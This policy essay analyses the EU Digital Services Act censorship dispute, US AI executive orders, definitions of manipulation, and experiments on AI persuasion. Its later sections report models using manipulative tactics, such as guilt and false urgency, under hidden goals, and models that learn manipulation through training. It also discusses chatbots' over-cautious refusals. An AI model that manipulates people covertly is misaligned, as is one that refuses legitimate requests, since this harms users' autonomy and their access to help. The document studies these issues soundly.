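Article 34, which is at the centre of the dispute, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess at least once a year the systemic risks their services pose in the Union. Hacker and colleagues summarise the four categories of risk as the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, risks to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being.

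Of the DSA's systemic risk categories, only the one on illegal content depends on what the law prohibits. An invented story about a candidate may be lawful and still harm civic discourse. Recital 84 asks platforms to consider information that is not illegal but contributes to the listed risks, including disinformation. According to PPC Land's *House committee exposes how EU's DSA targets American political speech*, House Republicans stress that platforms must mitigate risks from disinformation even when the content "is not illegal", which is a correct reading of the DSA.

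Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. Its examples include changing how a service recommends or moderates content, adapting its terms and conditions, and labelling deepfakes. Neither article requires a platform to delete a lawful post. A platform trying to limit election interference could, for instance, look for networks of fake accounts and leave genuine users' posts alone.

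It may nevertheless find deletion attractive. If a platform considers only money, it will remove a group of doubtful posts when

Δp × F > n × v

where Δp is the amount by which leaving the posts up raises the probability of a fine, F is the size of the fine, n is the number of posts and v is what each one earns. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. Suppose that leaving up a million lawful but doubtful posts raises the chance of that fine by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost is €3 million, or €3 per post, and few posts earn anything like that from advertising. The platform would remove them even though no official had asked it to.

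The DSA provides some protection against excessive removal of posts. Platforms must give users reasons for removing or restricting their posts and let them appeal. A platform that ignored freedom of expression in its risk assessment would also breach Article 34. But users can appeal only after a post has been removed, and regulators can see an election scandal more easily than they can see excessive removal.

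Scholars outside the transatlantic dispute have raised a milder version of the American concern. Hacker and colleagues review criticism that the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with platforms. They also cite constitutional doubts about how much political discretion such vague terms delegate, and to whom. These criticisms concern the law's design, whereas the House Republicans make the stronger claim that the Commission set out to silence its opponents.

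### Whether platforms remove lawful speech because of the DSA

The best evidence for the charge concerns TikTok. The House Judiciary Committee obtained an internal summary, dated March 2024, of changes to TikTok's worldwide rules. In it, TikTok described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "coded statements" that normalise unequal treatment, misinformation that undermines public trust, and media presented out of context. An authentic photograph can appear out of context, so at least some of these rules could lead TikTok to remove accurate material.

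The Committee has shown that a large platform changed its speech rules because of the DSA, which is significant. But the document does not show how much of the change the DSA required, or that the Commission dictated the new rules. TikTok chose the categories. The DSA also obliges platforms to explain their rules clearly, so a company might rewrite its guidelines to comply without making them stricter.

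The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are more direct evidence of what officials wanted. They recommend measures to make disinformation less prominent, labels from fact-checkers, and changes to terms and conditions that reduce the reach of misleading AI-generated content. The guidelines are formally voluntary, but according to an internal Meta note in the Committee's evidence, Prabhat Agarwal, who headed enforcement of the DSA, told platforms that if they departed from the recommendations they would need alternatives that were "equal or better". Particle.news' *House Judiciary Report Says EU's DSA Reaches Beyond Europe* reports that the French fact-checkers TF1 Info found that the Committee had confused these recommendations with legal duties. TF1 Info is right about the law, but a company has good reason to treat a recommendation as a minimum when the head of enforcement says that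 any alternative must be at least as good.

Other evidence is weaker. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, TikTok's internal guidance classified sentences such as "There are only two genders" as hate speech, although the company noted that some of the listed opinions were common in Slovak politics. This clearly restricted political speech, but the list also included deliberate misgendering, which TikTok had banned worldwide in February 2022, before the DSA became law. The Committee attributes such rules to a decade of European pressure, but the guidance does not show whether they resulted from that pressure or from TikTok's own preference.

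TikTok also reported removing more than 45,000 pieces of alleged misinformation before the 2024 European elections, on subjects including migration and climate change. The total does not show how many of these TikTok would have removed without the DSA, so it cannot be used to measure the law's effect.

In the July 2025 report, the Committee objected that European regulators had classified "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The sentence came from a workshop exercise in which a fictional user posted it with a picture of a woman in a hijab captioned "terrorist in disguise". The full post is much nastier than the sentence alone, but it is still uncomfortable to see officials use an ordinary political slogan in an example of illegal speech.

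European replies have mostly been dismissive. A Commission spokesman called the February 2026 report "pure nonsense" (quoted by Thunder in *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*). *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (Kaye, 2026) denies that there is any censorship or viewpoint discrimination. Kaye was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, so the judgement carries weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the TikTok document unless censorship means only a direct order from the state. Techdirt relies on the same narrow meaning when it argues that a private platform cannot censor by enforcing its own rules. Yet the question here is whether the state has induced the platform to adopt those rules, and American courts recognise that indirect coercion can violate the First Amendment.

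The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, defended the DSA by saying it ensures that "what is illegal offline is also illegal online", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *US bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* (2025). In a rebuttal of the July report, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the law to American rules on child sexual abuse material and copyright. These defences work for illegal content, but they do not address the duty to mitigate risks to civic discourse and elections, which extends to lawful speech.

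The DSA probably leads to the removal of some lawful speech, but nobody has shown how much. The evidence for a coordinated plan against conservatives is much weaker than the reports' language suggests.

### Whether the removals reach Americans

Barrot also insisted that the DSA has "absolutely no extraterritorial reach". Article 34 does describe the legal duty in terms of risks in the Union, but companies' responses can reach further. TikTok's 2024 rules applied worldwide. YouTube also enforces its guidelines globally, so a video that breaks them disappears for viewers in Ohio as well as in Austria. The Committee argues that platforms have little alternative to global rules, because separate rules for each country would be expensive, require constant tracking of users' locations, and be easy to evade with software that disguises those locations.

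A single set of rules is cheaper, but platforms can vary their rules by country when they have a strong enough reason. They routinely block posts in a single country when its law requires it. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States while keeping it elsewhere.

Ferguson's letter is more careful. He worries that companies will censor Americans to simplify compliance even when foreign governments' demands "do not technically require that", so he concedes that the decision may be the company's. He suggests that foreign governments might rely on companies to censor anyway. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that the Commission did.

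Some European officials took an interest in American speech. In August 2024, before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton warned Musk in a letter that "spillovers" into the EU could lead to measures under the DSA. Press reports at the time said the Commission had not approved the letter, and Breton left office the following month. The Committee responds that Breton was not alone. In May 2024, TikTok asked whether Commission Vice President Věra Jourová wanted to discuss preparations for only the European elections or also the American ones, and her office answered "both".

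The Committee's summary does not identify an American post that TikTok removed because of the meeting about election preparations, and such a meeting is not itself an order to delete anything. The summary's example of a specific removal dates from December 2022, when the Commission asked several platforms why an American documentary about vaccines was still online, and YouTube replied that it had taken the film down. This happened under a voluntary code on disinformation, before the DSA's duties applied to YouTube, but it is a clear case of officials complaining about a particular work and a company removing it.

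The DSA therefore has no legal force over what Americans post at home, but it can affect what they see when a company applies one set of rules worldwide. The Commission could reduce that effect by stating in its guidelines that platforms need not apply measures outside the EU.

### What the Commission fined X for

The Commission's stated grounds for fining X €120 million were that it had misled users with its blue checkmark, failed to keep a proper public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The checkmark had once meant that the company had verified the account holder's identity. After Musk bought the platform, anyone could pay for one, and the Commission concluded that this made it harder to judge whether an account was genuine. These grounds are much narrower than the Committee's claim that the fine was punishment for X's defence of free speech.

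None of the three breaches depends on the content of any post, and X could correct all of them without deleting a post. The Commission also did not fine X for breaching Articles 34 or 35. The fine is poor evidence that the DSA punishes opinions, though it shows that the Commission is willing to penalise an American platform whose owner opposes its rules.

The Committee says the penalty was only slightly below the legal maximum. If so, it is fair to question whether it was proportionate for one misleading symbol and two transparency failures. The Committee also objects that the decision would require X to give data about Americans to researchers around the world. That is a reasonable complaint about privacy and jurisdiction, but it has little to do with censorship, because giving researchers access to data does not remove posts.

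Ad archives and researcher access are also two of the main ways outsiders can discover covert influence campaigns. Treating enforcement of these requirements as censorship would rule out some of the measures against manipulation that interfere least with speech.

### Whether the charge extends to the AI Act

No US official appears to have attacked the manipulation provisions of the AI Act or the Code by name. In Paris, Vance named the DSA and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) adds the AI Act to the rules he criticised, but the transcript's passage on EU regulation does not mention it. The Munich speech named no EU law, and Ferguson's letter concerned only the DSA and the British laws. Torchio and Goodger report that US representatives lobbied over the drafting of the Code, but lobbying is different from publicly calling its manipulation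 entry censorship.

The dispute has nevertheless moved closer to AI models. The Committee subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025 as part of its inquiry into how foreign governments influence content moderation. The DSA also directly affects AI output that platforms carry. The Commission's election guidelines cover AI-generated content, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of Grok, its built-in chatbot. Officials who already regard the DSA as censorship could easily make the same accusation against the AI Act.

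A chatbot's refusal differs from the removal of a post because nobody's published words disappear. But the user loses access to information or help with writing, and may be unable to tell whether the refusal resulted from a law, a company policy or a mistake. The Code has no equivalent of the DSA's right to reasons and an appeal, so in this respect users have less protection from over-cautious refusals than from over-cautious removals.

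The worry about effects on Americans may also be stronger for models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a tendency to refuse certain requests that is trained into the model will be present in every country where it is used. A company could confine some safeguards to Europe by using different filters and system prompts there, but that would be of little use for a model that people download and run themselves.

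So far there is almost no evidence on whether the AI Act leads to the suppression of lawful speech, which is the central claim against the EU's rules. An official could cite the Code's reference to false content when pressing a company about its model's answers, but no document shows that anyone has done so.

Of the Committee's evidence, the material on voluntary codes should trouble supporters of the AI Code most. Before the DSA, platforms joined codes of practice on hate speech and disinformation that were also nominally voluntary. Google staff wrote in 2023 that they "[didn't] really have a choice" about joining, and that the Commission strongly influenced the agenda of the meetings. The Committee also reports that signing those codes now in effect protects platforms under the DSA. The AI Code offers its signatories a similar advantage. Companies do have a choice about the AI Code, since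 Meta has refused to sign it and still operates in Europe. But private meetings between companies and officials could affect models' answers without leaving a public record, which is another reason to publish the AI Office's comments on companies' lists of refused topics.

### US orders on what AI models say

Some critics reply that the greater danger to American speech is at home. *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, from the American consumer-rights group Public Knowledge, makes that argument about speech in general. The same argument about AI rests mainly on two executive orders.

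President Trump signed the first, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Models must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into their outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its model.

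The order applies neutrality unevenly, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour but names no conservative counterpart. Vance gave the background in Paris when he recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Those images were false, and a government has good reason not to buy a tool that misrepresents history. But deciding whether an answer about structural racism is accurate or ideological requires the same kind of political judgement that Republicans object to when the Commission makes it.

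The administration argues that the government is acting as a customer. In the order, it acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and claims only a duty not to buy untruthful ones. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement through disclosure, such as by disclosing the model's system prompt. A company that disagrees can decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else, whereas under the AI Act a company that wants any European customers must comply or face fines. This difference is real, and American courts give the government considerable freedom over what it buys.

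It does not remove the problem of side effects. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust its one model than to maintain a separate version for the government. Private users would then receive answers influenced by federal preferences. Ferguson described the same mechanism in his warning about Europe. If it is a reason to worry about the DSA, it is also a reason to worry about this order.

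The second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 December 2025, concerns state AI laws. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to identify burdensome laws, including any that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs". It also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides laws with that requirement, and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's main example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, could force a model to give false results to avoid treating groups differently.

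The administration presents the order as removing a control on speech, since developers are freer if states can't compel their models to produce false outputs. That argument is persuasive where a law does require falsehoods. But Colorado's law covers decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, and a ranking of job applicants is not simply true or false. Someone in the federal government would have to decide which outputs count as truthful, so the order raises much the same difficulty as the reference to false content in the EU's texts. An executive order also cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to agree.

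A state duty to reduce manipulation might conflict with this order even if it never mentioned a political subject. A model can mislead or pressure people using only accurate statements, by choosing which facts to present and when. Federal lawyers could see a law that made a developer change such a model as a demand to alter truthful outputs.

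## Telling manipulation from persuasion without judging the message

A law against manipulation could largely avoid that objection if it identified manipulation by how a model influences people, regardless of what the model tells them. Whether this is possible depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the late 1970s. Their accounts are still useful to a regulator because they are based on different features of an influence, and an assessor can check some of these features without judging the message.

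### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean openly giving someone arguments or incentives that they can weigh for themselves. A union organiser who tells a member that a new contract would raise her pay by €40 a month is persuading her to vote for it. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when the organiser threatens to have her beaten up. Deception causes a false belief, for instance that the vote is tomorrow when it is today.

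Coerced people still make their own decisions, in the sense that they know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in. A manipulator interferes with how a person makes the decision. Susser and colleagues think that nearly all deception is manipulation, but that someone can also manipulate people using only true statements.

They also point out that, strictly speaking, an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. Proving manipulation requires evidence of the manipulator's intentions and of the effect on the target, and evidence of the effect is often unavailable. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation likewise requires no proof that a vote changed.

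### Hidden influence, bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as **hidden influence**. In one of their examples, your friends know you want to drink less. They share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. The articles are accurate and you agree with the aim, but your friends have still manipulated you, because you didn't know they had a plan.

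Other philosophers object that a blatant guilt trip is manipulative even though it hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can treat it like any other consideration. In their view, if she cannot resist it, it is coercion, and if she can but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This reply is a bit too quick, since plenty of pressure is hard to resist without being irresistible. Still, a regulator who used their account would miss fairly little. If a chatbot openly nags people to vote for a party, most of them can close the window. The main exception is a companion chatbot whose users depend on it emotionally.

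The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a different worry, that "hidden" is too hard to define. Must a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues think not, because people correctly assume that health officials want them to stop smoking and are using fear to that end. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers. On this view, influence is hidden, roughly, when people don't know who is trying to influence them or why.

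On another account, manipulation **bypasses reason**. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the account covers almost nothing else, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip thinks about it first. But if it covers any influence that isn't rational, it includes wearing a smart suit to a job interview. Massimo Renzo offers a better version, in which manipulators exploit people's efforts to respond to reasons and cause those efforts to fail. This fits political campaigns well, since the voters they mislead are usually reasoning. But to apply it, an assessor would have to know which reasons voters ought to respond to, and that is a large part of what voters disagree about.

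Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a form of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, such as that a belief should be true or an emotion should fit the situation. Philosophers who hold this view differ over whose standards count. If objective standards count, an assessor must decide whether a voter's anger about immigration is appropriate. If the manipulator's own standards count, the assessor only has to show that a campaigner thought the anger unjustified and stirred it up anyway, which an internal email might prove. That version would be much safer for a regulator to use, but it is awkward to apply to a model, which may have no sincere opinion to compare with its output.

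Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for the trickery account because they can work without a trick. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that acting this way is also a mistake. Pressure sometimes does work this way, but a parent who buys a child a phone to end a month of nagging may have made a sensible choice.

In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a fourth account, based on **pressure**. They placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, which makes refusing awkward but not impossible. The account cannot explain why tricks that put no pressure on anyone are manipulative. Its supporters mostly answer that pressure is only one form of manipulation. That deals with the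 counterexamples, but the definition then lists separate forms without explaining what they have in common.

Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that influences resemble its clearest cases to varying degrees. Sunstein, more practically, proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the kinds a government should regulate. This seems the right approach for AI law, which doesn't need to settle borderline cases such as guilt trips.

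### What an assessor can check

Investigators can look for four signs of a manipulative campaign without judging its message. Payment and login records can show that an operator concealed its identity, and the instructions and personal data it gave a model can reveal hidden targeting. Investigators can measure scale by counting the people reached, and software can find automated repetition by comparing the timing and wording of posts. Confirming a match may require someone to read the posts, but not to decide whether they are right.

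Testing for falsity, harm to democracy or exploitation of bias requires judging the message. Official records can settle few political claims, and people may disagree about whether a campaign that persuades people their voting system is unfair is damaging democracy or trying to improve it.

A test based on exploitation of bias also requires someone to judge the wording, though it looks more scientific. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Both statements are true, and a doctor has to put one of them first. To call either one manipulative, an assessor needs a view of what a fair presentation would be. The choice of audience is easier to check. If an operator picked out people whose messages suggested anxiety and sent the frightening version only to them, an assessor with the relevant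 records could identify the targeting without judging the wording.

The four checkable marks are also common in legitimate politics. Dissidents hide their names, parties aim different leaflets at different streets, and charities send the same appeal to millions. A rule based on any one of these marks would cover far too much legitimate activity. A rule based on a combination of marks, such as one operator posing as many unconnected people, works better. Even then, enforcement might be partisan, because an official could investigate only the covert networks that support the opposition without mentioning what they say.

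### Three pairs of cases

The marks are easier to weigh in cases that differ in only one respect.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a road charge, and a bot correctly tells a resident that the charge would cost the average driver €90 a year. In one version, the bot says that it is automated and that a drivers' association runs it. In the other, it sends the same message but poses as a neighbour named Marta. The resident can check the €90 figure in both cases, but she can allow for the association's interest in the result only in the first.

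The second version becomes worse when Marta is one of ten neighbours whom the same bot has invented. Someone who hears the same view from several independent people can reasonably become more confident in it. In the simplest model

final odds = starting odds × rⁿ

where n is the number of independent people and r is how much each of them should raise the odds that the view is correct. Take r = 1.2 and a resident who starts at even odds. Ten real neighbours would multiply the odds by about 6.2 and bring her confidence to 86 percent. But all ten opinions come from one operator, so she should have multiplied only once, which gives 55 percent. She has reasoned correctly from a false belief about who was speaking and has ended up much too confident. Nobody needs to know whether the road charge is a good idea to see the error. This gives the Code's undefined word "distortion" one possible meaning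 that doesn't depend on the merits of the view.

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with part of this problem. It requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that the systems disclose that they are AI. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Commission adopted its final guidelines on the article in July. But a bot could disclose that it is an AI and still conceal the drivers' association, so the resident would not know what the bot was for.

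An operator could run 5,000 fake accounts posing as residents, all giving the cost of the charge as either the true €90 or a false €900. A rule against falsehood would stop only the €900 campaign, while a rule against posing as thousands of residents would apply equally to both.

The false campaign is worse, since it misleads residents about the cost as well as about who is speaking, but it is easier to answer because the council can publish its budget. The true campaign makes no false claim about the cost to rebut, so the only remedy is to expose the network. It still does harm. Residents learn the cost, but they also get a false impression of how many neighbours object to it, and the operator decides which other facts to leave out.

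A user asks a chatbot for the strongest case against building a nuclear plant and gets 400 accurate words. Another user asks for balanced advice on how to vote on the plant and gets the same 400 words. The answer is honest help for the first user, but it misleads the second about how the chatbot selected the facts, even though every sentence is true. President Trump's order on federal purchases of AI makes a similar distinction.

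This pair shows the limit of the content-free approach. If the company or a customer told the model to oppose the plant while appearing neutral, the instruction alone proves the concealment. If the slant came from training, no such instruction exists, so an assessor has to read the answer and decide what a balanced one would have contained. Publishing the model's instructions would help only in the first case.

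### The ban in Article 5(1)(a)

The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers finished AI systems, whether or not they use the most advanced models. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* divide it into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
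3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says that a ban with such heavy fines should be interpreted narrowly. The guidelines themselves are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final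 authority over interpretation.

Subliminal techniques include images too brief and sounds too quiet for people to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal vulnerabilities. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to commit a scam. The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, provided that they cannot control or resist it. It therefore combines the hidden-influence, trickery and pressure accounts of manipulation, much as some philosophers do when they count influence as manipulation if it fits any one of the three.

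The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite its use of the word "purposefully". A system may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards manipulation. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that someone must have intended the influence to be hidden, whereas Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it shows people good reasons. The Commission comes closer to Klenk, because it gives considerable weight to how careful the provider was. Under its guidelines, incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. The Commission treats a model's accidental false statements similarly, but is stricter when the system is used in a sensitive area such as health or elections.

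The Commission borrows from EU consumer law to assess whether a system distorts behaviour. An authority considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, or how a specific individual would react if the manipulation is highly personalised. It only has to show that a change in behaviour is likely, not that one has already happened. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead a consumer if a trader presents it badly, so a system could break the rule without making a false statement.

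The Commission describes an informed decision as one based on the relevant information, including the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. This works reasonably well for purchases, where people largely agree that buyers need to know the price and the terms, but there is no such agreement about what voters need to know. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft law, proposed four parts to an informed decision: comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. An authority cannot use the last part to find out whether manipulation occurred, because it would already need to know the answer.

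The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and adds that broader harm to society may compound them. This makes it doubtful that the ban covers the 5,000 fake accounts. The accounts use a deceptive technique and may change how people vote, but a resident who votes against a road charge because of them has suffered no injury and lost no money. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that political profiling could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

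Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that the ban covers too little because it rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will. In the election case, the harm condition is the more obvious obstacle. That condition is probably a sensible limit on a ban with fines this large, because without it national authorities would have to decide which votes people had cast improperly. The Code can be broader because it requires a company to assess and reduce a risk and does not prohibit a message.

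The guidelines contrast manipulation, which is usually covert, with persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent also matters, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and have freely agreed. An authority can check most of these criteria without judging any opinion.

Other parts of the Commission's contrast between persuasion and manipulation are less helpful, because applied literally to politics they would make ordinary campaigning look suspicious. The Commission says that persuasion provides "relevant and accurate information" and aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. But a candidate who asks for votes is pursuing their own interest, and an opponent will usually say that the candidate has left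 out something relevant.

### Reading the two definitions by their elements

An assessor can use records or measurements to check some elements of both the ban and the Code's entry, but must judge the message to assess the others.

| Element | Found in | Can an assessor check it without judging the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, by measuring images and sounds |
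| Purposefully manipulative techniques | Article 5(1)(a) | Partly: records show the targeting, but someone must judge the framing |
| Deception | Both | Yes for a false identity, no for a disputed claim |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Article 5(1)(a) | No, because someone must decide which information was relevant |
| Significant harm | Article 5(1)(a) | Mostly, since injuries and financial losses do not depend on anyone's opinions |
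| Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The Code | Yes |
| Personalised targeting and multi-turn conversations | The Code | Yes |
| Influence that people cannot reasonably detect | The Code | Yes |
| Strategic distortion | The Code | "Strategic" mostly yes, from instructions and coordination; "distortion" depends on its meaning |
| Possible damage to democratic processes | The Code | Rarely, except for matters such as a false polling date |

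The Code's entry has more elements that can be applied without judging the message, but its central term, "distortion", cannot, so the other elements cannot settle a case on their own. The AI Office could narrow the term by tying it to concealment. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a test of this kind, under which an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it came about.

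A company could measure this by assigning people at random to two groups and having its model make the same case to both. In one group, the model conceals who it is working for and why. In the other, it discloses both at the start. The part of the effect that depends on concealment is

D = E_hidden − E_disclosed

where each E is the group's average change in attitude. If the hidden version moves people 12 points and the disclosed version moves them 9, then D is 3. The other 9 points may be honest persuasion. This would improve on a risk tier based on the whole effect, which penalises a model for making good arguments.

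The measure has three weaknesses. People may dismiss a sound argument because a machine or a foreign government made it, and D would count their prejudice as distortion. A test with one bot per person would also miss the combined effect of ten fake neighbours, so the company would have to simulate the whole network. Finally, a companion chatbot that openly pressed lonely users to vote a certain way could be manipulative even with a D of zero. The Code's entry does not require concealment, so it might still cover that chatbot. If the AI Office limited "distortion" to concealment, it would have to leave such cases out or define them separately.

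## What experiments on AI persuasion show

Most researchers who study AI persuasion have measured the total change in people's attitudes, without separating out the part that depends on concealment. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much a model can manipulate people.

### How far one conversation moves people

Like the earlier example of a risk tier, most of the studies collect ratings, often from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation and include a control group.

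*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, with 76,977 responses from the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted an average of nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, participants who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect.

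Views of well-known candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained after a month. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9, according to Science in Poland, which reports that the effect was nearly three times as strong in Canada. In Massachusetts, where the conversations were about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, probably because fewer people had firm views on the measure. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though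 substantially bigger than the effect of campaign advertisements.

Other researchers have compared models with human persuaders. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates against a person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 six facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Models have since improved, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI was more persuasive than a group of people that included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

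*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closest to testing manipulation itself. It used the company's method to test Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3 percent of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone.

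On public policy, the model generally changed minds more often than the one-sided information cards that the control group read, whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, so ordinary one-sided argument seems to account for most of the effect on political opinions. In tests about investments and health supplements, however, telling the model to use manipulative tactics did make it more effective on some measures.

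### Whether size or training matters more

Hacker and colleagues read Article 3(65) of the AI Act to mean that manipulation counts as a systemic risk only if the most advanced models add a lot to the danger. If they are right, how much these models add matters legally.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in training computation makes a model 1.59 points more persuasive, or

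extra persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of operations used to train the smaller and the larger model. By this estimate, a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would move people only 1.59 points further than one at the EU threshold of 10^25.

Training methods can outweigh scale. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believe are the same size. The later version moved people by 11.8 points and the earlier one by 8.6. Grok-3 moved them by 9.1 points, although outside estimates put its training computation at roughly 12 times GPT-4o's. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a similar limit for written messages of about 200 words.

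The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used records of 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

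This is a problem for a law that focuses mainly on risks from the largest models. However, the researchers built the predictor from GPT-4o, so their method still needed access to a much larger model, and someone with only a laptop could not have repeated it exactly.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier evidence for personalisation also weakened when they fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026). The difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was no longer statistically significant. The Code names both personalised targeting and long conversations as concerns, but so far the evidence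 is much stronger for conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

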